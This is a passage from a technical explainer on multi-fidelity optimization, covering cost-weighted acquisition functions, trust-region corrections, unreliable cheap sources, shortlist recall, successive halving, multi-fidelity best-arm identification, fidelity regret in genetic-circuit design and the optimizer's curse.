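With two models available, the acquisition function has to rate pairs: this design in that model. Most versions divide the expected benefit of a run by its cost. Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, give a version based on expected improvement:

value = expected improvement in the expensive score × correlation between the two models at that design × (cost of an expensive run ÷ cost of this run).

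Suppose neither model has scored a blade angle of 28 degrees, where the expected improvement is 1.5 and the correlation between the models is 0.7. If a low-fidelity run costs a tenth as much as a high-fidelity one, its value is 1.5 × 0.7 × 10 = 10.5, compared with 1.5 × 1 × 1 = 1.5 for the high-fidelity run, so the program runs the low-fidelity model. At any single design, the low-fidelity run has the higher value whenever the correlation is greater than the ratio of the costs. With a ratio of 0.1, a correlation of 0.2 would be enough, although the low-fidelity score would then be a poor predictor of the high-fidelity one. Zanjani Foumani and Bostanabad (2025), in *Constrained Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Automatic Stop Condition*, warn that acquisition functions can sample very low-cost sources too often and so give inaccurate results, even in popular software. Their method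 also divides by cost, but it rates low-fidelity runs by how much they explore and high-fidelity runs by their predicted improvement.

A second family of rules estimates how much a run would reduce uncertainty about the best score achievable on the expensive model, then divides that reduction by the run's cost. Sifaou and Simeone use the same kind of ratio to choose between simulators in reinforcement learning.

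Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation*, do without a correlation. They assume that the cheap score is never more than a known amount ζ away from the expensive one, and fit a separate Gaussian process to each model. Their algorithm, multi-fidelity GP-UCB, repeats four steps:

1. It computes an upper bound for each design from the cheap data, μ_cheap + kσ_cheap + ζ.
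2. It computes another from the expensive data, μ_expensive + kσ_expensive, and keeps the lower of the two.
3. It picks the design whose remaining bound is highest.
4. It runs that design in the cheap model if kσ_cheap is still above a set threshold, and in the expensive model otherwise.

Suppose ζ is 2, and the low-fidelity data put one design's score at 4, give or take 0.5. Its high-fidelity score can then be at most 6.5, so it needs no high-fidelity run if another design has already scored 7 in that model. A design that the low-fidelity data put at 6, with the same uncertainty, could still reach 8.5, so it remains a candidate. More low-fidelity runs could reduce the 0.5 but not the 2, so the algorithm switches to the high-fidelity model once the low-fidelity uncertainty is small. Kandasamy and colleagues prove that nearly all the high-fidelity runs go to designs whose low-fidelity scores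 are no more than ζ, plus a small margin, below the best high-fidelity score. They also prove that, after an initial period of low-fidelity runs, the guarantee is never worse than that of the same method using only the high-fidelity model, apart from constant factors.

In practice nobody knows ζ. The researchers' program first sets ζ to 1 percent of the range of the first scores, and if it finds a gap between the models larger than ζ, it resets ζ to twice that gap. Manoj, Georgiou and colleagues (2025), in *On Some Tunable Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization Frameworks*, estimate ζ separately at each design, as the difference between the two models' predicted scores. Either estimate may be too small until the expensive model has been run near an exploit.

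Kandasamy and colleagues also tested a simple filter, which searched the low-fidelity model thoroughly and then ran the designs it found in the high-fidelity model, starting with those that had scored highest. The results hardly improved once the high-fidelity runs began, because the designs all clustered around the low-fidelity model's best point. Flynn's similar filter for genetic circuits did much better, so a filter's success depends on whether the shortlist happens to include designs that are good in both models. Multi-fidelity GP-UCB keeps some high-fidelity runs for designs away from the low-fidelity model's best point. On a test function with three models that used 1, 10 and 100 units of budget per run, it ran the lowest-fidelity model mostly on poor designs and the highest-fidelity model mostly on designs very close to the best one.

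### Letting the cheap model steer only near checked designs

*Trust-region* methods give the cheap model less freedom. The correction method that Peherstorfer and colleagues describe, which searches only within a limited distance of the current design, is one of these. For a current design x₀ with one variable, a common correction is

corrected(x) = cheap(x) + [expensive(x₀) − cheap(x₀)] + [slope_expensive(x₀) − slope_cheap(x₀)] · (x − x₀).

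Suppose the corrected model predicts a gain of 2 points for the best design within the allowed distance. If the high-fidelity model gives a gain of 1.8, the program moves to the new design and allows a longer step next time. If the gain is only 0.3, it moves but shortens the next step. If the score falls, it stays at x₀ and shortens the step.

Because the search moves in small steps, a design that exploits the low-fidelity model's errors can waste a high-fidelity run, but it can't lead the search far from designs that the high-fidelity model has confirmed. However, the search may stop at the nearest peak and miss a higher one elsewhere. It also needs gradients, which many simulators and nearly all physical experiments don't supply directly.

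The low-fidelity model also becomes less useful as the search approaches the high-fidelity model's optimum. Dixon, Bomarito and colleagues (2025) point out in *BISTRO* that the two models rarely have the same optimum. The corrected low-fidelity model can save many steps far from the high-fidelity optimum, but near it a simple quadratic fitted to the high-fidelity model may predict better. A trust-region method that keeps using the low-fidelity model can then end up slower than one that never used it. The BISTRO algorithm therefore uses the trust region only for the first part of the search. After that, it follows the slope of the high-fidelity model and uses the low-fidelity one only to reduce random noise, as control-variate methods do in reinforcement learning. It reduced computation by a factor of up to 29 in tests that included a space shuttle re-entry problem with 20 variables.

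In *MF-SCBO*, Palazzolo, Binois and Giraldi (2026) use the autoregressive surrogate inside a trust region that requires no gradients, for problems with up to 100 variables. One version centres the region on the best design already evaluated with the high-fidelity model. The other centres it on the design with the best *predicted* high-fidelity score, which may never have been run on that model. The second version can move sooner but loses some of the protection of centring on an evaluated design. Because the predicted centre could be unstable, they added a check on the surrogate's accuracy.

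### When a cheap model makes the search worse

Adding a low-cost model that is unrelated to the problem can make a search worse, even though one might expect the surrogate to learn to ignore it. Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*. They searched for the maximum of a standard six-variable test function, at a cost of 1 per run, with the help of a second source that cost 0.2. A common information-per-cost method beat a search without the second source when that source was a distorted version of the test function. When it was an unrelated function, the same method did much worse than the search without it and never caught up within the budget, on average over 100 repetitions.

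Mikkola and colleagues suspect that the method used too much of its budget to detect that the two functions were unrelated. Raising the cost of the useless source to 0.8 per run did not solve the problem, since the method still spent 82 percent of its budget there on average. The damage also grew when the researchers configured the surrogate to assume a close match between the two sources.

Some methods cope better with a misleading or uninformative low-fidelity model. Kandasamy and colleagues tested their algorithm with a low-fidelity model that was the exact negative of the high-fidelity one. The algorithm fell behind searches that used only the high-fidelity model at first, but eventually found a good design. *Kriging-based sequential design strategies using fast cross-validation techniques* (2012) reports a co-kriging method that did as well as ordinary kriging when the low-fidelity model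 was uninformative. The method divides its runs between the models according to how much each contributes to the total prediction error. However, it was meant to build an accurate surrogate over the whole range of designs rather than to find the best one.

The safeguard that Mikkola and colleagues propose runs two searches side by side. One uses all the data. The other imitates a search that has only the expensive model. In each round both make a proposal, and the program accepts the first search's proposal only if it passes two tests:

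- The combined surrogate must already be fairly certain of the expensive score of the design that the *second* search wants to run. Its standard deviation there must be no more than a limit c₁.
- The proposed run must provide at least a minimum amount of information per unit of cost, c₂.

If both tests pass, the program carries out the first search's proposal. It then gives the second search the combined surrogate's prediction in place of the expensive model's result, so that the imitation can continue. If either test fails, it runs the second search's design in the expensive model. At the end, it runs the expensive model once more, on the design with the best predicted score among those for which the combined surrogate's uncertainty is low enough.

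The accompanying theorem limits the harm. With high probability, the final design falls short of the one an expensive-only search would have found by at most

ε · max(T · M · d^(T+1), 2),

where T is the number of expensive runs the budget allows, d is the number of variables, and M, which is at least 1, measures how sensitively the next choice depends on the data. The user picks ε and a confidence level, and these determine c₁. For ε = 0.1 and 90 percent confidence, c₁ is about 0.05. The limit grows so fast with T that it soon means nothing. With six variables and ten expensive runs, it is at least 360 million, for scores that run from 0 to 1. Mikkola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is useful only in the first rounds, and explain that it covers a worst case in which the program accepts every proposal from the first search. The proof also assumes that the combined surrogate correctly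 describes how the two sources are related. A surrogate that was wrongly confident about an irrelevant source could pass the first test when it should fail.

The experiments are therefore better evidence for the safeguard than the theorem is. With the unrelated function, the protected search stayed close to the search that used only the expensive source. In a test with three extra sources, only one was useful enough to justify its cost. Unprotected methods made about 40 percent of their queries to the other two, while the protected versions mostly avoided them and found better designs. When the cheap source is good, protection sometimes slows the search. One test tuned a program that predicts the progress of diabetes, using quick training runs with 10 decision trees as the cheap source and full runs with 100 as the expensive one. One protected method did nearly as well as its unprotected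 counterpart, but another fell behind in the second half of the budget.

*Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Causal Priors* (Hossen, Javidian and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to problems with several goals, such as making a robot both fast and energy-efficient. No single design is best at every goal, so the search looks for a set of designs in which none can improve on one goal without getting worse on another. It measures progress by *hypervolume*, the size of the region of outcomes that the set equals or beats. Each round, the program runs the combination of design and model with the largest expected gain in hypervolume per unit of cost. It also learns a diagram of which settings cause which effects, because a correlation that holds in a simulator may disappear on the real system. Hossen and colleagues prove a bound on the method's performance relative to a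 search that uses only the top model, and report better results than existing methods on problems in robotics, machine learning and healthcare. The causal diagram requires that no unmeasured factor influences two of the measured quantities at once, which is a demanding assumption.

### How cheap and how accurate the cheap model has to be

Sabanza-Gil and colleagues measured when adding a low-fidelity source reduces the budget a search needs. They described each low-fidelity source by its cost relative to a high-fidelity run and by R², the share of the variation in high-fidelity scores that a straight-line fit to the low-fidelity scores explains. They defined success as the budget saved in reaching 90 percent of the improvement that a search using only high-fidelity runs achieved.

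On two mathematical test functions, a source with a cost ratio of 0.1 and an R² above 0.9 saved up to 53 and 33 percent of the budget. With a cost ratio of 0.5 and an R² below 0.75, the savings turned into losses of 7 and 11 percent. They then tried three sets of real candidates:

| Problem | Cheap source | Expensive source | Cost ratio | R² | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 608 porous materials for separating xenon from krypton | Simplified calculation (15 minutes) | Detailed simulation (230 minutes) | 0.065 | 0.98 | 68% |
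| 641 molecules, energy of dissolving | Molecular simulation | Laboratory measurement | 0.1 | 0.88 | 59% |
| 1,134 molecules, response to an electric field | Quantum-chemistry calculation | Laboratory measurement | 0.167 | 0.99 | 56% |

When the researchers worsened the third problem's low-fidelity source to a cost ratio of 0.5 and an R² of 0.49, one acquisition function saved 7 percent of the budget and the other scored −1, the value they assign when a search never reaches the target. They recommend a cost ratio below about 0.1 and an R² above about 0.8 as a starting point. These figures are rough because the third problem, with its original source, exceeded the recommended cost ratio and the search still saved more than half the budget. The researchers also chose the real problems because their low-fidelity sources were good.

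The savings also depended on how good a result the user wanted. On the test functions, they became losses when the target was the best score found by the search using only the high-fidelity model. Dixon and colleagues likewise observed that low-fidelity models help least near the optimum.

A single R² can also hide the low-fidelity model's errors on the best designs, where accuracy matters most. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues calculated R² from 100 randomly chosen designs. Only 2 of the 608 porous materials come within 1 percent of the best one, and a random sample of 100 would miss both about 70 percent of the time. R² could then be very high even if the low-fidelity model badly misjudged both.

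In *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Errington and colleagues (2026) varied the two properties separately. They built 126 test conditions from the third problem, with different combinations of R² and of overlap between the two sources' ten best candidates. In each, they compared Gaussian processes with neural networks that learn from the low-fidelity data first and then fit a correction to the high-fidelity data. The networks' advantage over the standard Gaussian process grew steeply as the overlap shrank, while R² made almost no difference at a given overlap. The experiment didn't compare these surrogates with a search that uses only high-fidelity data, so it doesn't replace the guideline of 0.8. But it suggests checking whether the two models agree about the best candidates before relying on their overall correlation.

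The choice of surrogate made a large difference on real molecules and materials. On the porous materials, the best network ended with an average shortfall of 0.41 from the best candidate, against 6.55 for the standard Gaussian process. The Gaussian process did better on a smooth function with two variables, with a shortfall of 0.07 against 0.43. Lee and colleagues attribute the reversal to the Gaussian process's assumption that scores vary equally smoothly everywhere. Part of the networks' advantage did not depend on informative low-fidelity data, since they also did better on a set of solar-cell molecules where the R² was only 0.02.

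### The top model's own error

All these methods define success by the top model's score. Kandasamy and colleagues set ζ to zero for the highest level, and Palazzolo and colleagues do the same with their error bound. Hossen and colleagues assume that the target can be observed without bias, though possibly with noise. This assumption is reasonable when the top level is a laboratory measurement of the property that matters, as in two of the three chemistry problems. For the porous materials, the top level is a simulation, so the 68 percent saving applies to finding the material with the highest simulated score.

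When ρ is 1, the correction δ is B − A, which leaves out the shared error S. S can also make a low-fidelity model look more trustworthy. Suppose that across a set of designs the real values have a variance of 1, each model's own error has a variance of 0.25, and none of these are correlated. The R² between the models is then (1/1.25)² = 0.64, below the guideline. Adding a shared error with a variance of 2, uncorrelated with the rest, raises the R² to (3/3.25)² = 0.85, which meets the guideline even though both models now predict the real values much less accurately.

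Both models overrate plan R, the quadcopter's shortcut under the shelf, by the same amount. With the propeller's settings for δ, running plan R on the higher-fidelity model would reduce the uncertainty from 2.0 to 1.2 for neighbouring paths through the gap, but it would not lower their predicted scores. Repeating the run would give the same score.

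## Which candidates to send to the expensive simulator, and how many

As with the chains of simulators in reinforcement learning, if the lower-fidelity model overrates a bad plan, it usually wastes only a run of the expensive simulator, but if it underrates a good plan, that plan may never be checked. A shortlist therefore needs high *recall*, meaning a high chance of including the best plan.

### The chance that the best plan makes the shortlist

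Rescale the cheap scores and the real values so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that they follow bell curves with correlation ρ. A plan with real value z then has the cheap score

ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · e,

where e is a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the engineer promotes every plan that scores above a cut-off c, this plan passes with probability

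Φ((ρz − c) / √(1 − ρ²)).

The best of 1,000 plans has a z of about 3.24 on average, and the cut-off for the shortlist, the top 1 percent of scores, is about 2.33. With a correlation of 0.8, the lower-fidelity model gives the best plan an average score of 0.8 × 3.24 = 2.59. That is above the cut-off, but the error has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the best plan misses the shortlist about a third of the time.

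| Correlation | Recall with 10 plans promoted | With 50 | With 100 | Plans needed for 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 305 |

An R² of 0.8, the threshold given in the previous section, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89, which is just enough for 90 percent recall with ten plans.

The formula uses the low-fidelity model's correlation with reality. Engineers usually have to estimate this by comparing the low-fidelity model with the high-fidelity one, and an error shared by both models makes the estimate too high. In the example at the end of the previous section, where the shared error is large, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.92, and the plan that the high-fidelity model would rate highest has a 96 percent chance of making a shortlist of ten. But the low-fidelity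 model's correlation with reality is only 0.55, so the plan that is really best has a 26 percent chance of making the shortlist.

Missing the best plan matters less if a plan nearly as good gets through. *Ordinal optimisation*, a method from control theory, aims to find a good enough plan, which is easier than finding the best one. *Ordinal Optimisation for the Gaussian Copula Model* (Chin, Rowe and colleagues, 2019) calculates the chance that a shortlist includes at least one plan from the best few percent. One suggested use is tuning robot controllers in simulation before testing them on a physical robot. With 1,000 plans, a correlation of 0.5 and a shortlist of ten, the best plan has a 21 percent chance of making the shortlist, but the chance that at least one plan from the top 1 percent makes it is about 74 percent.

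These figures still assume bell curves. For other kinds of error, as long as the error is unrelated to a plan's real value, Chin and colleagues prove only that the chance is at least

1 − (1 − α)^m,

where m is the length of the shortlist and α is the fraction of plans that count as good. For ten plans and the top 1 percent, this minimum is about 10 percent, the same as for ten plans drawn at random.

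Exploits can reduce a shortlist to that minimum. In the first section's example, where the simulator overrated ten of 10,000 plans, a shortlist of ten contains only exploits, even though the correlation between scores and real values is 0.99 if the real values range evenly from 0 to 5. A shortlist of 20 would also include the ten best of the remaining plans.

Real data can show the same gap between correlation and recall. Lee and colleagues tested a filter that runs the high-fidelity model on the candidates with the best low-fidelity scores. For the porous materials, the two sources' rank correlation was 0.998, but the filter's best material still fell short of the best available by 4.52, compared with 0.41 for the best neural network. For the molecules' response to an electric field, R² was about the same as for the porous materials, but the two sources agreed almost perfectly on the top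 1 percent, and the filter's best molecule was almost as good as the best available.

### Setting the length in advance

Chehade and Karaki (2025), in *BOOST*, give formulas for how many designs to score in each model. They apply them to a microgrid, a small power system with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The cheap model must score enough designs, N, to make it likely that at least one of them is good:

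N ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − α),

where P is the required probability. For a 99 percent chance of including a design from the best 5 percent, N is 90. The number to re-score, s, comes from the probability that the s designs with the best cheap scores include at least k of the g designs that are really good:

sum from i = k to min(g, s) of C(g, i) · C(N − g, s − i) / C(N, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the formula for a random draw, so it gives the cheap model no credit for its ranking. It is cautious as long as that ranking is better than chance. Eighteen designs drawn at random from 90 include at least one of the ten best about 91 percent of the time.

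With these numbers, 90 and 18, the method found the best design and took 52 percent less computing time than scoring all 100 possible designs in the expensive model. However, Chehade and Karaki used synthetic data on which the two models ranked the designs almost identically, so a much shorter list would also have worked. The expensive model adds only one rule, which stops the diesel generator from running below a minimum output. Re-scoring designs in the expensive model would not reveal an error in the demand or sunlight figures, because both models use them.

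Chains with more stages need several cut-offs, and each one limits which candidates later stages can evaluate. *Optimal Decision Making in High-Throughput Virtual Screening Pipelines* (2021) therefore considers all the stages of a molecular screen together and divides the computation among them to get the most benefit from the total.

### Successive halving

With a fixed shortlist, every promoted plan gets the same high-fidelity check. *Successive halving* instead uses a little computation on every plan, drops the worse half, uses more on each survivor, and repeats until one plan remains. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, used it to choose hyperparameters, the settings a designer fixes before training a machine-learning model. Their low-fidelity model is a partly trained version of the final one, and fidelity rises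 with further training.

Each round gets an equal share of the budget. With 16 plans and 64 units of training, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Plans left | Units for each plan | Total for each survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

Dividing the budget evenly would give each plan 4 units. Halving gives the last two plans 15 each, but it rejects eight plans after a single unit.

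Whether it is safe to reject plans early depends on how fast their scores approach the final ones. Suppose that after t units every score is within γ(t) of its final value. Two plans are certain to be in the right order once γ(t) is less than half the gap between their final values. Poor plans have a large gap to the best one, so a rough early score is enough to reject them. Jamieson and Talwalkar give an example with n plans whose final values are evenly spaced. The budget needed to guarantee finding the best plan grows roughly as 4n log₂ n, compared with n² if the budget is divided evenly among the plans. With 100 plans, the first figure is a little over a quarter of the second.

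In practice nobody knows γ(t), so successive halving can't confirm that its winner is the best plan. But its result is provably never much worse than that of an even division. In one experiment, with 100 settings for a classifier, successive halving reached the same low error more than ten times faster than an even division. In another, on predicting film ratings, the even division took two to eight times longer.

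The method can drop a plan that starts slowly but finishes well. *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) describes a version that keeps the plans with the best predicted final scores. It starts with a prior estimate for each plan and updates it using the scores so far and a model of how scores change during training. A slow starter can then survive an early round if the prior or the model predicts that it will improve.

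### Allowing for a simulator's bias

More training brings a partly trained model closer to its final score, but more runs of a biased simulator only give a more precise estimate of its biased score. *Multi-fidelity best-arm identification* accounts for this bias. Each plan is an arm, as in the bandit problem described earlier. The engineer knows the cost of a run and the largest possible error ξ at each level, and wants to find the best arm at the top level with high probability for the lowest total cost.

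*Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification* (Poiani, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) presents an algorithm that starts at the lowest fidelity and runs every remaining plan there. It drops a plan only if the plan would still trail another after allowing for random noise and bias. Suppose the bias is at most ξ = 2 points and noise adds 0.5 points of uncertainty. The leader's highest-fidelity score could then be 2.5 points below its low-fidelity score, and a rival's could be 2.5 points above, so the algorithm drops only rivals that trail by at least 5 points. After a set number of runs, it moves up a level.

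In the worst case, a lower-fidelity simulator scores the best plan ξ too low and a rival ξ too high. No method can use that simulator to reject the rival unless the gap between the two plans at the highest fidelity is more than 2ξ. The algorithm is guaranteed to reject the rival only if the gap is more than 4ξ. If all the plans are closer together than that, the lower-fidelity runs may not help. Poiani and colleagues need an extra assumption about how computation and error change from level to level to guarantee that these runs won't add much computation to the search.

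Poiani, Degenne and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification*, found that an efficient search may need to test different plans at different levels. In their example, an expensive run costs ten times as much as a cheap one and ξ is 0.1:

| | Cheap score | Expensive score | Share of budget in the best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 0.5 | 0.6 | 62%, all on expensive runs |
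| Each of four other plans | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10%, all on cheap runs |

If a plan's low-fidelity and high-fidelity scores differ by at most 0.1, a plan that scores 0.4 in the low-fidelity simulator can score at most 0.5 in the high-fidelity one. That is enough to reject it once another plan has a high-fidelity score of 0.6. But if the best plan has a low-fidelity score of 0.5, we know only that its high-fidelity score is at least 0.4. Low-fidelity runs are therefore a good way to reject weaker plans in this case, but confirming the best one requires high-fidelity runs.

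The 2022 algorithm compares plans only within a fidelity level. The low-fidelity scores differ by 0.1, less than the 0.2 that bias alone could explain, so the algorithm can't reject any plan until it reaches the high-fidelity simulator. In this test, it used more compute than an algorithm that ignored the low-fidelity simulator. The 2024 algorithm used the least compute, and as the required confidence rises, its compute use approaches the lowest that any algorithm could achieve. It learns how to allocate simulator runs as it goes, because the right allocation depends on which plan is best, and the engineer doesn't know that in advance.

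### Fidelity regret in genetic circuits

In the study of genetic circuits described in the first section, Flynn calls the loss from trusting the cheap model completely *fidelity regret*:

regret = max over all designs d of s_expensive(d) − s_expensive(d_cheap),

where s_expensive is the expensive model's score and d_cheap is the design with the highest cheap score. Dividing by the range of expensive scores puts the regret on the first section's scale from 0 to 1.

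The circuits are small enough that every design can be scored. A design is a choice of three or four *gates* (genes that switch other genes off) from a library of gates that laboratories have measured one by one. With two layouts for each size and five libraries from three organisms, there are 21,362 designs. The model that takes the least compute predicts a circuit's average output. The models that take more compute predict how much the output varies between cells, how much the circuit slows the cell's growth and how quickly it responds.

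Mean regret was 0.369, but regret was zero in six of the 72 test cases and at least 0.5 in 25. In a typical case, the lower-fidelity model's top-ranked design was better than about 93 percent of designs for quality across single cells, but better than only 55 percent for growth burden, hardly an improvement on a random pick. One yeast library had a mean regret of 0.113 for quality and 0.801 for burden. Much of the burden regret occurs because the lower-fidelity model does not represent the load that a circuit places on a cell.

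The size of the regret in any one case is also uncertain. Flynn counted each set of gates once, in a fixed order, although the order affects how a circuit performs. When Flynn scored every possible order in eight cases, regret stayed above zero in all of them but changed by 0.273 on average, and the largest value fell from 0.999 to 0.123. The expensive models also calculate a circuit's performance from measurements of its separate gates, and without laboratory tests of whole circuits, nobody knows how large the errors are.

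Most design spaces are too big to score completely, so engineers would have to estimate regret from a sample. Flynn found that estimates from random samples approached the true value as the samples grew. Samples of the low-fidelity model's top-ranked designs underestimated regret, because they leave out good designs that the model ranks too low. An engineer who wants to know what a shortlist misses therefore has to run the high-fidelity simulator on some designs that the low-fidelity model does not rank highly.

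### More search can raise or lower the regret

Flynn also had language models propose circuits, without training them further. The two that gave usable results were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Opus 4.5, both from 2025. In one method, the program gave the model the low-fidelity score of its last design and prompted it for a better one. Mean regret rose from 0.602 after one round to 0.742 after five. In an evolutionary version, which also returned the low-fidelity scores to the model, mean regret rose from 0.605 to 0.711 over four generations.

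In a third method, the model proposed many designs without seeing any scores, and the program kept the one with the highest low-fidelity score. With more proposals, regret fell from 0.901 to 0.782 for Haiku and barely changed for Opus (0.880 to 0.885). Regret rose clearly with more search only when the model saw the low-fidelity scores. The method without feedback was still no safer, because its regret was high from the start. Each average comes from only about ten runs, and the confidence intervals for one and five rounds of feedback overlap.

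A control experiment gives better evidence of the cause. For one yeast circuit, Flynn used the same low-fidelity score to select from the same proposals, but evaluated the selected designs with two different higher-fidelity scores. When the higher-fidelity score measured growth burden, the low-fidelity model's top-ranked design had a regret of 0.771, and more search raised the regret of the selected designs from 0.558 to 0.674. When it measured how clearly the circuit's on and off states differed, the top-ranked design was the best one, and more search lowered regret from 0.313 to 0.199. More search brought the selected designs closer to the low-fidelity model's top-ranked design, which helped or hurt depending on how good that design was under the higher-fidelity score.

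For the same reason, a better optimizer can end up with a worse design. Opus found the design with the highest possible score on the lower-fidelity simulator in 86 percent of runs, compared with 60 percent for Haiku. Its regret was 0.053 higher than Haiku's, although the confidence interval for that difference almost reaches zero.

### How much of the budget to spend on re-scoring

Flynn's rule of using 34 percent of the budget for re-scoring left an average regret 0.016 above the lowest achievable, compared with 0.034 for using only the high-fidelity model and 0.305 for trusting the low-fidelity one. Across 360 combinations of test case and budget, the rule beat the low-fidelity model in 330. Against the high-fidelity model alone, it won 161, tied 37 and lost 162, so its advantage there is lower average regret rather than more frequent wins. Flynn had no other library on which to test the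 34 percent figure.

A more elaborate rule first estimated the rank correlation between the two models, then decided whether to re-score, use only the high-fidelity model or accept the low-fidelity model's top-ranked candidate. It did no better, with an average excess of 0.017. In 63 of the 360 combinations, a larger sample led it towards the wrong decision. Flynn also compared successive halving with four adaptive methods, including multi-fidelity best-arm identification. Successive halving did significantly better than relying on the low-fidelity model in 86 percent of comparisons, and the adaptive methods did so in 80 percent. Flynn reimplemented the adaptive methods, one of them only approximately, so the original programs might do better.

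The order in which the search used the models also mattered. In one test on the yeast library, a search that used the lower-fidelity model for the first quarter of the budget and the growth-burden model for the rest recovered 89 percent of the regret. Using the burden model throughout recovered 94 percent. Using the burden model for the first half and the lower-fidelity model for the second recovered only 17 percent, because the search ended by following the misleading score. For single-cell quality, where each high-fidelity run uses about 30 times as much of the budget as a burden run, no mixture clearly beat the lower-fidelity model alone.

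Flynn also tried to correct the low-fidelity score with a learned prediction of the discrepancy. For designs that searches had returned, the prediction typically explained 74 percent of the variation in the discrepancy for growth burden but only 21 percent for single-cell quality. When Flynn fitted the yeast library's quality correction to designs outside the top 10 percent of low-fidelity scores and applied it to those inside, the corrected scores had errors 34 percent larger than the uncorrected ones. A correction can therefore make scores less accurate for the designs that a search is most likely to promote.

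Another approach is to skip the higher-fidelity model and prefer designs that look safe in the lower-fidelity one. Flynn made an *ensemble* of lower-fidelity models with slightly different parameters and scored designs cautiously, for example by averaging each design's worst predictions. Of 608 such selections, 61 had lower regret than the ordinary selection from a lower-fidelity model, 137 had higher regret and 410 had the same. The spread of the ensemble's predictions was barely correlated with how far a design fell short in the higher-fidelity model (median absolute rank correlation 0.094). Every member left out the same biology, so varying the parameters could not reveal what was missing. In the largest library, every member ranked the same design first, and none of the 152 cautious selections changed the regret.

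## Why the best score at the expensive stage is too high

After the higher-fidelity simulator scores a shortlist, the engineer usually picks the plan with the highest score and treats that score as a forecast of the real trial. On average the forecast is too high, even if the simulator overrates plans no more often than it underrates them. This is because choosing the highest score favours plans that the simulator happens to overrate, as it does with the lower-fidelity simulator. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

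### How the choice creates the error

The simplest case is a set of plans that all have a real value of 0, scored by a model whose errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Any one score averages 0, but the highest score does not:

| Plans compared | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the winner | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

With 100 plans, the chance that no error exceeds 2 is only 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent.

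The effect doesn't depend on bell curves, as a short proof by Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, makes clear. Let w be the plan with the highest score and b the plan that is really best. Then

score(w) − value(w) ≥ score(w) − value(b) ≥ score(b) − value(b).

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as w, and the second because w scores at least as high as b. If the scores are unbiased, the last difference averages zero, so the winner's overstatement averages at least zero.

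The top score is overstated less when the plans differ more in real value, because the best plan then wins more often on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give the average overstatement for three plans: 0.85 if their real values are equal, 0.54 if they are 1 point apart, and 0.21 if they are 2 points apart. (The original article had printed the last two figures as 0.22 and 0.05.) The plans on a shortlist have all done well in the lower-fidelity model and are often close in real value, so the overstatement at the expensive stage tends to be near the high end of this range.

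A longer shortlist also inflates the winning score more. If the engineer promotes only one plan, there is no selection among higher-fidelity scores to inflate its score. If the engineer promotes ten equally good plans and takes the highest scorer, the simulator's errors raise the winning score by an average of about 1.54 standard deviations of that error. A longer shortlist is more likely to include the best plan, but its winning score is a worse forecast of the real-world result.

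Choosing the plan with the best score does not select for errors that affect all plans equally. Smith and Winkler compare two equally good plans, each of which the model is equally likely to score too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the winner's score is too high 75 percent of the time. If the errors always match, it is too high only 50 percent of the time and is right on average. Even an error that the lower-fidelity and higher-fidelity models share can differ from plan to plan, in which case both stages favor the plans whose scores it raises.

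### How much to lower the winning score

Suppose the plans' real values follow a bell curve with average m and variance τ², and the model adds an independent error with variance σ². The best straight-line prediction of a plan's value from its score has a slope equal to the covariance of value and score divided by the variance of the score. The error doesn't vary with the value, so the covariance is just τ², and the prediction is

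estimated value = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] · (score − m).

The fraction in square brackets is the *shrinkage factor*. If the distributions are bell curves, the prediction equals the average real value of all plans with that score.

If m is 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the factor is one half. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest-scoring of 100 plans scores about 2.51 × √2 = 3.55, and its expected true value is half of that, about 1.77.

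| Plans compared | Winner's score | Winner's real value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

As the pool grows, say from ten plans to 1,000, the top-scoring plan gets better, but its score also overstates its real value by more. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse affects the estimate, not the decision. With 100 plans, the best one available is worth 2.51 on average and the top-scoring one only 1.77, but an engineer who has only the scores has no reason to prefer another plan.

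The formula does not depend on how many plans were compared. It gives the right average for every plan given its score, so it also holds for the plan that scored highest.

When some scores are noisier than others, shrinkage can change which plan ranks first as well as the estimated values. If τ is 1 and m is 0, a plan that scores 4 with an error standard deviation of 2 has an estimated value of 4 × 1/5 = 0.8. A plan that scores 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 has an estimated value of 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6. Smith and Winkler therefore recommend ranking options by their shrunken estimates.

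Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. The variance of the scores of randomly chosen plans estimates τ² + σ², but separating the two parts requires independent knowledge of the errors. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) instead develop estimates that are equally likely to be too high or too low after the selection, and confidence intervals that remain valid.

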